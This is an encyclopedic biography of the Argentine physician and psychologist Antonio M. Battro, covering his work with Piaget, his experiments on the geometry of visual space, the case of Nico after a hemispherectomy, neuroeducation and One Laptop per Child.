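# Antonio M. Battro: physician, psychologist of learning and member of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences

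## Training in Buenos Aires and Paris, and research with Piaget in Geneva

Antonio M. Battro is an Argentine physician and psychologist who studies how children learn. In the 1960s he worked with the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who built much of his theory of infancy on close observation of his own three children. Battro started from that theory and made strong claims about what children can learn and how early. He helped to found neuroeducation, the field that joins brain science, psychology and teaching. He later ran the education side of One Laptop per Child, a non-profit organisation that designed a low-cost computer for schoolchildren, and promoted computers for hundreds of thousands of children at a time. He is also a member of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Vatican's international scientific academy.

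Battro trained first as a doctor at the University of Buenos Aires and then took a doctorate in experimental psychology at the University of Paris, according to the biography printed with a talk he gave for the Buenos Aires City Government's *Educación en el siglo XXI* (2010). The biography also lists a post as associate director at the École pratique des hautes études, a Paris research institution, in the Sorbonne's laboratory of experimental psychology. According to *Antonio M. Battro*, an undated profile from the American prize foundation XPRIZE, Piaget invited him to Geneva, and Battro also co-founded and presided over a centre for philosophical research in Buenos Aires.

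Neither profile gives Battro's date or place of birth, the years of his degrees or the year Piaget invited him. The only direct statement of when he was in Geneva is his own remark, in the 2010 talk, that he worked with Piaget in the sixties. The publication of his French dictionary of Piaget's terms in 1966 fits this well. Information about his later years is also limited. A biography on the podcast site Spreaker lists publications up to 2017, the last of them a preface to a book on ecological education. XPRIZE describes him in the present tense as a member of the Ceibal foundation in Uruguay. Neither page mentions his death, but neither is evidence that he is still working.

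### The Geneva centre and Piaget's theory

Piaget opened the International Centre for Genetic Epistemology at the University of Geneva in 1955. Genetic epistemology is the study of how knowledge develops, in children and in the history of science; "genetic" refers to this development, not to genes. Piaget thought that studying it could help answer questions that philosophers had usually tried to settle by reflection alone, such as what a number is or why we take one event to cause another. He wanted to know how a person who lacks the concept of number or cause comes to have it, which researchers can investigate by giving children problems and watching what they do.

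Piaget brought logicians, mathematicians and physicists to Geneva to work with psychologists, usually on one theme at a time, such as number or causality. The psychologists gave children tasks, the theorists worked on the concepts involved, and the group debated the results before publishing them. Visitors and returning collaborators made up a good part of the staff. One was the Polish psychologist Alina Szemińska, whose years there, from 1967 to 1972, are the subject of a historical study by Ratcliff and Tau (2021), *A window on the theatre of micro-interactions*. Battro's medical training and Paris doctorate in experimental psychology made him a fairly natural recruit.

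Piaget's central idea was that children build knowledge by acting on things. A baby who pulls a blanket to reach a toy is learning about objects and distances long before anyone could explain it in words. Children fit new experience into the ways of acting they already have, which Piaget called assimilation. When the fit fails badly enough, they change those ways of acting, which he called accommodation. The process is slow and resists correction from outside. Edith Ackermann, a psychologist who worked with Piaget and later at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), stresses in *Piaget's Constructivism, Papert's Constructionism* (2001) that children have good reasons for holding on to their views when the evidence seems to go against them.

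Piaget divided this development into four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, up to about age two, the child knows the world through movement and the senses. In the pre-operational stage, from about two to seven, the child can use words and images but reasons from how things look at the moment. Concrete operations follow, from about seven to eleven, and then formal operations. The ages are approximate. Piaget cared about the order, since each stage reorganises what the earlier one made possible.

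An "operation" in this theory is an action that a person can carry out and reverse in the mind. The standard example uses two equal glasses of water. An adult pours one into a taller, thinner glass, and most four-year-olds say that the tall glass now holds more. An eight-year-old will usually say that the amount is the same, because one could pour the water back, or because the new glass is taller but also narrower. The older child has mentally undone the pouring, an operation that is concrete because it applies to things the child can see or handle.

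In 2010 Battro described formal operations as "operations on operations". Suppose a pupil has a pendulum and must find out what makes it swing faster. The length of the string, the weight on the end and the force of the push might all matter. A younger child can compare two pendulums but tends to change several things at once. An adolescent can list the possible combinations, hold everything constant except the string, and draw a conclusion, then do the same for the weight. The adolescent is now reasoning about the comparisons themselves. Piaget thought this ability appeared from around eleven or twelve, roughly the start of secondary school. Decades later, Battro objected to educators who used this age as a reason to keep computers from young children.

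Piaget described what children at a given stage have in common but, as Ackermann points out, paid little attention to context, to the tools and media children use, or to differences in personal style. This is a well-known weakness of his theory, and much of Battro's later work dealt with these subjects.

### A dictionary of Piaget's terms

Battro's first substantial contribution to Piaget's school was the *Dictionnaire d'épistémologie génétique*, a reference book published in 1966 with a preface by Piaget. Pergamon published an English edition in 1973 as *Piaget: Dictionary of Terms*. The biographies don't describe how Battro compiled the dictionary.

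Readers needed it because Piaget had been publishing since before the First World War, across biology, psychology, logic and philosophy, and gave ordinary words technical senses. He called a child "egocentric" if the child could not yet take account of another point of view, for instance how a model mountain looks from the far side of the table. The term had nothing to do with selfishness. *Décalage*, French for a gap or time-lag, is his term for the way what seems to be a single ability develops at different times for different tasks. Children typically grasp that a ball of clay keeps the same amount of clay when someone rolls it out, then a year or two later that it keeps its weight, and later still its volume. A reader who didn't know the term might take the delay for a contradiction in the theory of stages. "Operation" is the easiest to misread, since a psychologist, a surgeon and a mathematician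 would each understand it differently, and the centre employed people from several such backgrounds.

### Stakes in a field: the geometry of visual space

Battro's own experiments from the 1970s dealt with perception. Piaget had argued that perceiving and reasoning obey different rules. He held that perception distorts, and that reasoning can correct the distortion but not remove it. For example, a straight road seems to narrow towards the horizon even to a viewer who knows that its edges are parallel. This raises the question of whether the distortion has a regular geometry of its own.

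Rudolf Luneburg, a mathematician who specialised in optics, had proposed in the 1940s that it does. He treated the space that a person sees as a Riemannian space, meaning one in which a formula gives the distance between any two neighbouring points and in which the rules of school geometry may fail. How far they fail at a given place depends on the curvature, K. Where K is zero, as on a flat sheet, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Where K is positive, as on a sphere, they add up to more, and where K is negative, as on a saddle, to less. For a horizontal plane at eye level, one can write Luneburg's kind of distance formula as

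ds² = (dx² + dy²) / (1 + K(x² + y²)/4)²

Here x and y are the coordinates of a point in perceived space, with the viewer at the origin, and ds is the apparent length of a very short step. K is the same across the whole plane.

Luneburg assumed that the curvature was constant because we seem able to imagine an object sliding or turning without changing its shape or size. Only spaces of constant curvature allow every figure to move this way. In a space where the curvature varies, a triangle that fits in one place may not fit in another.

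The classic test uses "alleys" and dates to the German psychologist Walter Blumenfeld in 1913. An observer in a dark room looks along two rows of small lights, one on each side of the line of sight. The farthest pair stays fixed, and the observer adjusts the nearer lights, in one task until the rows look straight and parallel, and in the other until each pair looks as wide as the farthest. On a flat plane, both tasks have the same answer. Blumenfeld's observers placed the equidistant rows outside the parallel ones, which Luneburg read as a sign that K is negative.

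A setting worked through with numbers makes the reasoning clearer. The figures here are an illustration and do not come from Battro's data. Let the farthest pair of markers appear at a depth of 1 unit and 0.2 units apart, and let the observer now place a nearer pair at a depth of 0.2. For the equidistant task the answer is 0.2 by definition, whatever the curvature. For the parallel task, suppose that "parallel" rows are the straightest possible lines that leave the viewer's left-right axis at right angles. If K is −1, half the width of the near pair, w, satisfies

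tanh w = tanh(0.1) × cosh(0.2) / cosh(1)

which comes to w ≈ 0.066, or a full width of about 0.13. If K is +1, ordinary tangents and cosines replace the hyperbolic ones, and the full width is about 0.36.

| Curvature of visual space | Near pair, set to look parallel | Near pair, set to look equally wide |
|---|---|---|
| K = −1 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| K = 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| K = +1 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The experimenter can therefore tell the sign of K just from which rows lie outside, and can estimate the size of K from the gap between them. Converting apparent units to metres on the ground requires a further rule, but this doesn't change which rows are outside.

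Battro and his colleagues di Pierro Netto and Rozestraten took the task outdoors. Battro (1976) reported in *Riemannian geometries of variable curvature in visual space* that 46 people used stakes in large open fields to make 406 alleys. The smallest measured 5 metres by 1, and the largest, with the same proportions, measured 240 metres by 48. The laboratory results had suggested that each person's visual space had a constant negative curvature. If so, the value of K computed for each person should have been negative and the same for every alley. Over ninety computed settings, however, K ranged from −1 to +1. The observers behaved in some settings as if their visual space were saddle-like, and in others as if it were more like a sphere.

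This is good evidence against applying the laboratory result to ordinary outdoor vision. The range of sizes far exceeded what a darkened room could hold, and a change in the sign of K is a more serious failure than a spread of values around a negative average. The paper's title also claims that visual space has a Riemannian geometry of *variable* curvature, but the argument for this is less secure. The formulas normally used to calculate K from an alley assume that K is constant throughout that alley. When the resulting values disagree, something in the model is wrong, but not necessarily the assumption that K is constant.

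The rule that ties physical to apparent distance may also be at fault. Luneburg based it on convergence, the angle between the two eyes' lines of sight. For eyes 6.5 centimetres apart, that angle is about three-quarters of a degree for a stake 5 metres away, but only about a sixtieth of a degree at 240 metres, which is too small to help much. People looking across a field must rely heavily on cues that the dark room was meant to exclude, such as the texture of the ground and the height of a stake in the view, so a model based on convergence could fail there for that reason alone.

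The philosopher Patrick Suppes took up the general difficulty in *Is visual space Euclidean?* (1977). He began by asking how anyone could test such a proposition, and noted that many people assume visual space must be Euclidean because physical space very nearly is. Battro published a short follow-up, *Visual Riemannian space versus cognitive Euclidean space* (1977), in the same volume of the journal *Synthese*. Its title summarises his position, in terms Piaget would have recognised, that we see in a Riemannian geometry but reason in a Euclidean one.

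Later research has supported the negative result more than it has supported any single replacement. Around 2000 the Dutch physicist Jan Koenderink and colleagues measured the curvature of the horizontal plane more directly, by having observers aim a pointer at distant targets, and they too found that it changed with distance. Other methods have produced other geometries, and many researchers now think that the answer depends partly on the task. Researchers still study the variable-curvature idea, however. Turski (2023), in *Riemannian geometries of visual space*, approached it theoretically, using a model of two eyes with slightly asymmetric optics.

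### Logo, Papert and disabled children

By the early 1980s Battro had turned to computers. In the 2010 talk he recalled Boston at the start of that decade, when schools had to keep any computers they had on the premises. The only source for this is his own account, and he did not explain what he was doing there. There may be a connection to Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had also spent time in Geneva and was then across the river at MIT.

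*Seymur Papert*, a Spanish-language article on technology in education, dates Papert's work with Piaget to 1958–1963. Battro's "sixties" at the centre may overlap with the end of that period or begin after it, so the two men may not have met there. Both had Piaget as a teacher, and Papert drew from him the practical lesson that if children learn by building, they should have better things to build with. Papert named this view constructionism to mark both its debt to Piaget's constructivism and its extra claim that people learn especially well when they are making something others can see and discuss, such as a sandcastle or a computer program.

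In *Teaching Children Thinking* (1970), Papert complained that "technology and education" usually meant using new gadgets to teach the same old lessons, and he compared computer drill to the training of pigeons. As an alternative, he and his colleagues developed Logo, a programming language for children. A child typed commands to move a "turtle", which on most screens was a small triangle that drew a line behind it. Education Week (1983) reported Papert's claim that this could help children understand angles, curves and large numbers through trial and error, and described Logo as the product of his five years with Piaget.

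To draw a square in Logo, a child tells the turtle to go forward 100 steps and turn right 90 degrees, four times. When asked for a triangle with equal sides, many children try a turn of 60 degrees, because they have learned that its corners measure 60. The turtle then draws three sides of a hexagon. The correct turn is 120 degrees, and a child can discover why by walking the path on the floor. Someone who walks once around the triangle and ends up facing the same way has turned 360 degrees, so each of the three equal turns must be a third of that. Once the triangle works, the child can name the list of commands and use it as a single command in a larger drawing, for example to make the roof of a house. This somewhat resembles an operation on operations, and a child can do it well before secondary school. The drawing alone doesn't show whether the child is reasoning formally in Piaget's sense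 or has only learned a handy trick within Logo.

Battro brought Logo to children with disabilities. His book *Computación y aprendizaje especial* ("Computing and special learning") appeared in Buenos Aires in 1986, and in 1989 he and Percival Denham, an Argentine colleague, published another on computing for deaf children. XPRIZE also credits him with research articles on using information and communication technologies to rehabilitate disabled children.

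Logo's appeal for this work is fairly clear. A child with little control of the hands may be unable to hold a pencil steady but can press a key, and the turtle's line comes out as straight as anyone else's. A deaf child sees the result immediately, without a spoken explanation. If a drawing goes wrong, the commands can still be inspected and changed, so a teacher or doctor has a record of how the child approached the problem. In Piaget's terms, the computer allowed a kind of action that the child's body had made difficult and so, if knowledge comes from action, a way to learn. That is a reason to expect benefits, but the biographies that mention this work report no comparison with children taught by other means. Battro kept using Logo in clinical work into the 1990s, most notably with Nico, a boy growing up with one working hemisphere of the brain.

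## The boy with one working hemisphere, and the growth of neuroeducation

Nico, an Argentine boy, was born with weakness down his left side because parts of the right half of his brain had formed abnormally. He still walked before he was nineteen months old and spoke in sentences shortly before he turned two. At twenty-two months he had two epileptic seizures. The seizures returned eight months later, with convulsions and loss of consciousness, and medication did not stop them. When he was three years and seven months old, his family decided on surgery. Battro used the case in his short book *Half a Brain is Enough* (2000) to ask how a child could do so well at school with only one working hemisphere.

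The surgeons had planned a smaller operation, in which they would remove part of the right temporal lobe, disconnect the right frontal lobe, and check the result with electrodes on the brain's surface. The electrodes still picked up abnormal discharges from the rest of the right side, so the doctors talked to Nico's parents and went on to a functional hemispherectomy. In an anatomical hemispherectomy, surgeons try to remove all the cortex on one side. The functional version involves removing less and disconnecting more, according to the review *Diagnosis and Surgical Treatment of Drug-Resistant Epilepsy*. This lowers the risk of two late complications, iron deposits on the brain and a build-up of fluid.

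In Nico's case, surgeons removed the central part of the right cortex, a strip along the midline, and the whole temporal lobe. They left the rest of the frontal lobe and the back of the hemisphere, but cut their connections to the brain stem and the left hemisphere. A Publishers Weekly review, *Half a Brain Is Enough* (2001), wrongly reported that doctors had cut out the entire right hemisphere. Allen's 2002 review, also titled *Half a Brain Is Enough*, described the operation correctly but gave Nico's age as four. Battro later wrote of "total removal" in "infancy", which is imprecise on both points. Describing the operation as total removal makes little difference to an account of what Nico could do afterwards, since disconnected cortex can't guide behaviour, but it misinforms families who may be considering the surgery.

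Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite side of the body and processes vision from the opposite half of the visual field. Nico limps, has little use of his left arm, and has left hemianopia, meaning that he is blind in the left half of each eye's visual field. These impairments are usual after a hemispherectomy. *Motor Recovery After a Hemispherectomy*, a 2026 review, notes that the leg and upper arm may partly recover through other motor pathways, while fine hand movements generally do not.

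He never lost his speech, he was walking within days, and the seizures stopped. At school he came top of his class in some spoken and written language tasks. Five years after the operation, Battro measured the boy's IQ at 109, somewhat reluctantly, because he thought IQ a poor measure of intelligence. The verbal score was 118 and the performance score, which depends on tasks such as arranging blocks and completing pictures, was 97. Both are in the normal range, but a verbal score 21 points higher is what one would expect in a child who had lost the hemisphere that is usually dominant in spatial tasks.

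### The computer as a prosthesis

Battro met Nico when the boy was five and began using computers to support his schooling. In his account, the remaining half of Nico's brain was "functionally transformed into a whole brain again" and took over skills that normally depend on the other side. Some published evidence supported this view. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and Charles Polkey reviewed fifty-one papers in 1992 and found no gross deficits on many of the visual tasks that right-hemisphere damage usually affects, including spatial orientation and the perception of faces. But they criticized most of the studies for not controlling for factors such as the age at which the illness began.

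Nico struggled with handwriting and drawing. His right hand worked well because the intact left hemisphere controls it, so paralysis doesn't explain the difficulty. Drawing also requires a sense of how parts fit together in space, which losing the right hemisphere would tend to impair. Battro gave him a computer, which he called an "intellectual prosthesis". Nico could write on the keyboard without forming letters by hand, and in Logo he could draw by typing commands, which turns a spatial task into something closer to writing sentences. Publishers Weekly reported that he could soon draw and type on the computer better than anyone in his class.

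This is good evidence that the computer helped him show what he could do. It is weaker evidence that his left hemisphere had taken over the missing skill, because he typed the commands to avoid drawing by hand and could have done so without regaining that skill.

Battro also reasoned that if half a cortex can do the work of a whole one, a whole one with computers to help might reach "incredible levels of competence". Allen objected that Battro never explained what an incredible level would be, and that the idea resembled the myth that people use only a small part of their brains. Allen also asked why a word processor should count as a machine and a pen should not. The objections are fair. Nico reached ordinary competence by an unusual route, but that doesn't show how much a child with two hemispheres could achieve.

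The argument from numbers is no better. Battro put the number of neurons in the human cortex at 10¹² and argued that half of them would still be a very great number. Later counts give around 16 billion, roughly a sixtieth of his figure, though half of that is also large. He made a better point in the same chapter, that Nico had fewer active neurons than a person with microcephaly, an abnormally small brain, and yet developed normally. Battro attributed this to the normal structure of Nico's left hemisphere, so organisation seems to matter more here than the number of neurons.

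### Depth, letters, fencing and painting

*The art of fencing and painting with a half brain*, Battro's essay for a 2014 volume in honour of the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner, returns to Nico, by then a young man, and describes two tests of his vision. One used the random-dot stereograms of the vision scientist Béla Julesz. Each stereogram has two fields of random dots, identical except for a patch that is shifted slightly sideways in one of them. Coloured filters send one field to each eye. A viewer cannot find the shape with either eye alone, but one whose brain compares the two images sees the patch floating in front of or behind the background.

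Researchers have usually treated the right hemisphere as dominant for this ability, and in some older studies adults with right-sided damage failed such tests more often than those with left-sided damage. Nico passed easily. However, the result is less surprising than Battro suggests, because the left visual cortex receives the right half of the view from both eyes and so already has the two images it needs. Nico's success shows that one hemisphere can compare them, but the left hemisphere may be able to do that in anyone.

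In the other test, the person copies a large letter made of small ones, such as an M made of z's. People with right-hemisphere damage tend to reproduce the z's and lose the M, and people with left-hemisphere damage tend to do the opposite. Nico reproduced both, which is the more telling result because people normally rely more on the right hemisphere, the one he lost, to see the overall form. Battro doesn't give scores, the number of trials or results from other people of Nico's age, so it's hard to judge whether his performance was normal or only good.

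By then Nico had moved to Madrid, left school at eighteen and earned a certificate in office computing. He had also taken up fencing with all three weapons, a sport which suits someone with one strong side. He belonged to a national wheelchair-fencing team and still fenced upright with non-disabled partners. Switching between the two meant relearning how to use his body, because wheelchair fencers compete in fixed chairs, using the trunk and one arm.

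Nico also painted, from photographs and from life, and sold some of his pictures. Battro was most impressed by a self-portrait Nico made with a mirror. After a right-hemisphere stroke, some artists leave out or distort the left side of a portrait because of a failure of attention known as neglect. Hemianopia is a loss of sight, and a painter who knows that half the view is missing can turn his head. Nico's portrait was complete, which is decent evidence that he had no serious neglect. It also complicates the argument about computers. Nico drew poorly by hand as a child, and Battro turned to Logo to get round this, but years later, after art lessons and much practice, Nico was painting by hand.

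Battro had known Nico for more than fifteen years by this time and did not pretend to be detached. In the book he had aligned himself with what the Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria called "romantic science", which tries to preserve the richness of a single life. He gave two of Nico's paintings as prizes to young scientists; Nico had given him the first, and he had bought the second. Over the years he learned details that no clinic would have recorded, but he judged Nico's fencing and painting as a friend.

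### Nico and Brooke

Mary Helen Immordino-Yang studied Nico more independently for her doctorate at Harvard, comparing him with Brooke, an American who had lost his left hemisphere at eleven, also because of epilepsy. She wanted to know how each of them dealt with the tone of voice that shows whether a speaker is sincere or joking. The right hemisphere usually handles much of this, while the left leads in grammar and word meanings.

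*Different Brains*, a unit of the teachers' course Neuroscience & the Classroom, describes how the boys did on two tests. In one, they heard two short phrases in which nonsense syllables had replaced the words, and had to match the melody. Immordino-Yang expected Brooke to do well and Nico to struggle a bit, but Nico did significantly better than his peers and Brooke significantly worse. In the next test, which looked harder, the boys had to judge whether a speaker in stories from everyday life was being sarcastic. Brooke did extremely well.

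Their explanations differed even more than their scores. When asked how he knew a speaker was joking, Nico said he had "just heard it", while Brooke speculated at length about the speaker's state of mind and acted out the tones. Both were moderately accurate on a test of facial expressions, but when Nico made mistakes, he tended to see emotional faces as neutral.

Immordino-Yang concluded that each boy had turned the problem into one that suited his remaining hemisphere. Nico seemed to treat a sarcastic tone as a category to memorise, much as a Mandarin speaker learns that one syllable has different meanings at different pitches. Brooke treated nearly everything as a question about feelings, even in tasks where feelings were irrelevant. Battro thought that Nico's left hemisphere had become a whole brain, whereas Immordino-Yang thought that it still worked like a left hemisphere, but on a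 wider range of problems. Her account explains more, because it covers both Nico's success with the nonsense syllables and his trouble with faces. If his left hemisphere had simply taken over the work of the right, his results on both would be expected to be ordinary.

It is still an interpretation she reached after seeing the results, and the boys differed in much besides the side of surgery. Brooke was more than seven years older than Nico at the time of his operation, and they grew up with different languages. Immordino-Yang (2008), in *The Stories of Nico and Brooke Revisited*, wrote that both had compensated to "previously unexpected degrees", and there is some reason to think them exceptional. Spezzaferri, Paul and Brown, in *Social perception and ability to evaluate sincerity of speech*, tested fifteen adults who had lost the use of a hemisphere in childhood, ten of them the right,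 against sixteen controls. The patients identified basic emotions as well as the controls did. They were worse at judging sincerity and sarcasm, and worse again at telling sarcasm from lies, even though the researchers included only people with IQs above 70 and allowed for differences in IQ.

### One case and several hundred

Nico's case alone is enough to disprove the claim that no child can develop normal intelligence without a working right hemisphere. We can't tell from it how often children develop this way, or why Nico did. We also can't tell what the computers contributed, since nobody knows how he would have done without them.

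Nico's case is harder to interpret because his right hemisphere developed abnormally before birth. It had polymicrogyria, in which the cortex forms too many small folds. His left hemisphere may have been doing some of the right's work from the start, and the surgeons may have removed tissue that contributed little and disrupted the rest of the brain. If so, his case is evidence about how a brain develops with one abnormal hemisphere, and much weaker evidence about what happens when a healthy brain suddenly loses half its cortex. Battro warned readers to extrapolate with care, and said the outcome might be different after an operation on the dominant left hemisphere at a later age.

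Nico did unusually well even among children who have the same surgery. Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues, in *Determinants of intellectual and developmental outcomes in a multicenter pediatric hemispherotomy cohort* (2025), followed 296 children and adolescents who had one hemisphere disconnected between 2000 and 2016. At a median of about two years after surgery, 84% were free of seizures. Only 11% had an IQ or developmental score in the normal range, which the study defined as above 85. Impairment was mild in 16%, moderate in 22% and severe, with scores below 55, in 51%. Polymicrogyria, which Nico had, reduced the odds of a better result by about 70%, yet he did as well as the top group. The researchers could not compare scores before and after surgery, so the figures don't show how much of the impairment came from the operation and how much from the disease.

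The side of the operation also seems to matter. In *Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy*, Paul (2026) presented preliminary results for 35 patients, who had a mean IQ of about 81 after right-sided surgery and 63 after left-sided surgery. The highest score was 98, eleven points below Nico's 109, even though Paul had excluded patients who could not speak and those whose development was delayed before their seizures began.

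Even so, the surgery usually helps. *Functional Outcomes of Pediatric Hemispheric Surgery* (Granovetter, Cline and colleagues, 2026) draws on a registry in which parents and other guardians reported on 200 patients. After surgery, 73% acquired a diagnosis that affected thinking or learning, and 94% acquired one that affected vision. But 86% became free of seizures, and 99% of the guardians said the patient's quality of life had improved.

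The newer evidence is mixed on Battro's specific claim that the left hemisphere can take over from the right. Reading words usually depends more on the left hemisphere, and recognising faces more on the right. Michigan Public (2023) described a study of both skills in 40 people, aged 6 to 38, who had lost half their brain early in life. The study found that half a brain can adequately support both skills, according to the National Eye Institute's *Word and face recognition can be adequately supported with half a brain* (2022).

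The most direct counter-example is a boy whose right hemisphere surgeons removed when he was six months old. Smith and Young (2022), in *Does the Isolated Left Hemisphere Show Plasticity for Visuo-spatial Functions?*, reported that at six he had average language but marked difficulty with spatial skills. Smith and Young (2026), in *Growing up without a right hemisphere*, tested him again at ten and found that his spatial skills were still impaired, with no sign that the left hemisphere had taken them over. If an early operation were enough, he should have done better than Nico, who was three years older when he had his. The left hemisphere can evidently support good spatial skills in some children and not in others, and researchers don't yet know why.

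### Neuroeducation and its critics

In the book, Battro proposed the name "neuroeducation". He had begun writing about Nico as a visiting scholar at Harvard's Graduate School of Education in 1997, and he returned there as a visiting professor in 2002 and 2003. His main ally was Kurt Fischer, a developmental psychologist who was building a programme at Harvard called "mind, brain and education". The two were among the founders of the International Mind, Brain and Education Society in 2004, and they ran a school on the subject at the Ettore Majorana centre in Erice, Sicily, where researchers and educators met each year. The society's journal started in 2007 and published Immordino-Yang's comparison in its first volume. Four commentaries on it appeared the following year, according to *Case Reports*, a publication list from her research centre, USC CANDLE.

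In 2008 Battro, Fischer and the French astrophysicist Pierre Léna edited *The Educated Brain*, a collection of essays that grew out of a meeting at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. One contributor was John Bruer, the field's best-known critic, who had published an article called "Education and the Brain: A Bridge Too Far" in 1997. Bruer headed the James S. McDonnell Foundation, which funded much research on the mind and brain.

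Bruer was attacking advice that educators had drawn from three findings. Young children form connections between neurons very quickly and later lose many of them. Some abilities, such as normal vision, need the right experience during an early period. Rats that grow up in complex cages develop more connections than rats in bare ones. Popular writers concluded from these findings that schools must teach as much as possible while children are very young. Bruer replied that people go on learning long after the number of connections has peaked, that the early periods concern abilities nearly everyone develops without lessons, and that a complex cage is closer to a rat's natural life than to a good nursery school. He rejected applying neuroscience directly to teaching, but he thought cognitive psychology, the study of how people remember, read and solve problems, could guide teachers, and that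 neuroscience might in turn inform cognitive psychology.

Battro had already conceded part of this in 2000, when he wrote that the new brain science was "very distant from the demands of common classroom practice", though he expected this to change quickly. Fischer and others replied to Bruer that psychology was already part of their field, and that scientists and teachers should design research together, somewhat as teaching hospitals combine treatment and study. They also pointed to reading. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, another contributor to *The Educated Brain*, argued that reading uses cortex that evolved to recognise objects. Since an object is the same object when it faces the other way, this helps explain why so many beginners confuse b and d.

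That explains the mistake and may reassure a worried parent, but it doesn't by itself tell a teacher how to correct it. The lessons that Neuroscience & the Classroom draws from Nico and Brooke have the same limitation. One is that a stripped-down exercise may be harder for some pupils than the full task, as the nonsense syllables were for Brooke. This is useful advice, but it rests on how the boys performed, and a teacher could act on it without knowing which hemisphere either of them had lost. Knowing about the hemispheres helped Immordino-Yang decide what to test. On the whole this fits Bruer's picture, in which psychology connects neuroscience to teaching.

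Teachers pick up ideas about the brain from many places, and some are false, such as the belief that pupils are either left-brained or right-brained learners. In *Neuroscience beliefs in education among teachers in Argentina*, García, Carballo-Márquez and colleagues (2026) put 58 statements about the brain to nine experts and 1,139 teachers from Argentina and other Latin American countries. The two groups disagreed on 60% of the statements, and on more than a third the gap was large, mainly because teachers accepted well-known myths. Teachers who had studied neuroscience as part of their degrees were more likely to believe the myths, while those who had trained in it outside their degrees were less likely to.

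The survey can't show that either kind of training caused the difference, since teachers who seek out extra courses may already be more careful readers. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that adding neuroscience to teaching degrees would alone reduce belief in the myths. It's also unclear how much the myths harm pupils. In 2018, Jared Horvath and colleagues found that award-winning teachers believed nearly as many of them as other teachers did.

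## Education chief of One Laptop per Child

In a 2010 talk for the Buenos Aires City Government, Battro, as Chief Education Officer of One Laptop per Child (OLPC), attacked the belief that using a computer early is bad for a child, which he considered a myth about the brain. The exact dates of his post are uncertain. A listener's notes, *One Laptop per Child* (2008), show him presenting the project at a conference in Las Vegas in March 2008, but don't give his title. An undated organisation chart in OLPC News' *Bye Bye Chuck Kane, Hello New OLPC Organization Chart* lists him as education chief, and a July 2013 statement by OLPC (2013) identified him as director of its learning team.

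Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, announced OLPC in 2005 as a plan to make a $100 laptop for children in developing countries. Papert supported it. The project produced the XO, a small, tough laptop with a screen that children could read in bright sunlight and a radio that linked it to nearby XOs without the internet. Governments ended up paying about $200 for each one, but Severin and Capota (2011), in *One-to-One Laptop Programs in Latin America and the Caribbean*, note that observers credit the announcement with pushing other manufacturers to make cheap laptops.

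In *Reflections and actions concerning a globalized education* (about 2007), Battro expected six countries, including Brazil and Nigeria, to start that year with the first millions of laptops. According to *Brecha digital y educación* (De María and Bartesaghi, 2023), neither Brazil nor Nigeria went ahead, and Nigeria withdrew because of the cost. By 2010 Battro put the worldwide total at over two million laptops and said the world needed a billion.

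### Five principles and a vaccine

Battro based his Buenos Aires talk on five principles. He called them universal, but they match OLPC's own listed core principles. The child should own the laptop and take it home, because a few hours a year in a school computer room is like learning the violin by playing once a week. Children should start very young. Every child and teacher in a community should get a computer at once, which he called digital saturation. They should all be connected, and everything on the system should be free and open.

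Battro compared saturation with vaccination. He credited the idea to Jonas Salk, who developed the first successful polio vaccine and with whom he had worked for a time in California. As Battro told it, Salk thought that a vaccine resembles education because it leads the body to make its own antibodies. This fits Piaget's view of learning. Battro argued that education ministries should try to reach everyone with laptops, as health ministries do when they decide to vaccinate. He said that the benefits were proven and that small pilot projects therefore no longer made sense.

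Salk's vaccine is an awkward precedent for this because researchers tested it before its general use, in a 1954 field trial in which some 400,000 American children randomly received either the vaccine or a placebo. By 2010 nobody had published a comparable trial of OLPC, and a year later Severin and Capota described the research on such programmes as inconclusive. Even Uruguay, Battro's favourite example, had started with a pilot, in the department of Florida in 2007.

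The rest of his talk contains a better argument for saturation. If children learn by communicating and by teaching one another, researchers will learn little about the effect of thirty laptops by putting one in a class of thirty. But they can saturate some schools, chosen at random, and compare them with others. Battro called Uruguay, with 500,000 children and teachers on one platform, the largest cognitive laboratory in the world, but giving everybody a laptop leaves no control group.

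### The click option and digital intelligence

Battro's case for starting young rested on the "click option", his name for the simplest yes-or-no choice, such as whether to press a button. *Homo docens*, a short undated essay he wrote for OLPC, calls it a basic unit of human behaviour. Babies can make this choice months after birth, and researchers at Harvard and in Geneva had used it in experiments with them. In 2007, Battro and Percival Denham, his co-author on computing for deaf children, proposed that the click option was the core of a "digital intelligence". They wanted to add this to the list drawn up by Howard Gardner, who holds that people have several fairly separate intelligences, such as the linguistic, the musical and the spatial.

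Battro also gave this answer to educators who wanted to withhold computers until pupils reached formal operations in secondary school. He argued that a child who can click before learning to talk can use a computer long before adolescence. He added that people who learn a second language early process it in the same brain areas as the first, while late learners have to use other areas. He joked that computing was also a second language, called "digitalese".

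Battro was right that a child doesn't need formal operations to draw, record music or write a story on a laptop. Piaget's theory, in which young children learn by acting on things, doesn't require them to wait. Battro's comparison of computing with language is much weaker. Children pick up speech without lessons from people who talk to them all day, but he gave no evidence of a similar early period for computing, which many people have learned in middle age. A baby's ability to press a button also doesn't show whether a laptop will help a six-year-old learn to read.

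The click option, a choice between yes and no, is a poor way to define a special intelligence in people who are good with computers, because the skill lies in knowing which answer to give. A grandmaster and a beginner can both enter a chess move with two clicks, and Battro himself pointed out that nearly all animals can press a button or lever. The mathematical argument for the click option is that a series of n yes-or-no answers can pick out one of 2ⁿ possibilities, so twenty are enough to identify one item among 1,048,576. Anything a computer stores, from a sonnet to a game of chess, can be represented by such answers.

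Gardner also required more than a core operation before counting an ability as an intelligence. He asked, for instance, whether brain damage can destroy or spare it independently of other abilities, and whether it has its own course of development. For digital intelligence, researchers would at least want to find people whose skill with computers is not explained by their skill at logic, language or spatial tasks. The click option can't supply that evidence. It is more useful as a research tool, because a press is easy to record and time. Battro predicted that schools would soon use it to assess pupils.

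### Homo docens and Socrates' geometry lesson

*Homo docens* is Latin for "the human who teaches". Battro argued that all animals learn, but humans are unusually good at teaching and start in early childhood. He thought that children are eager to show others how a device works, and that they learn more themselves by doing it. In Las Vegas he said that millions of computers in children's hands would mean millions of teachers. This idea also addressed a practical worry about OLPC, since few adults could master the new machines before the lessons began.

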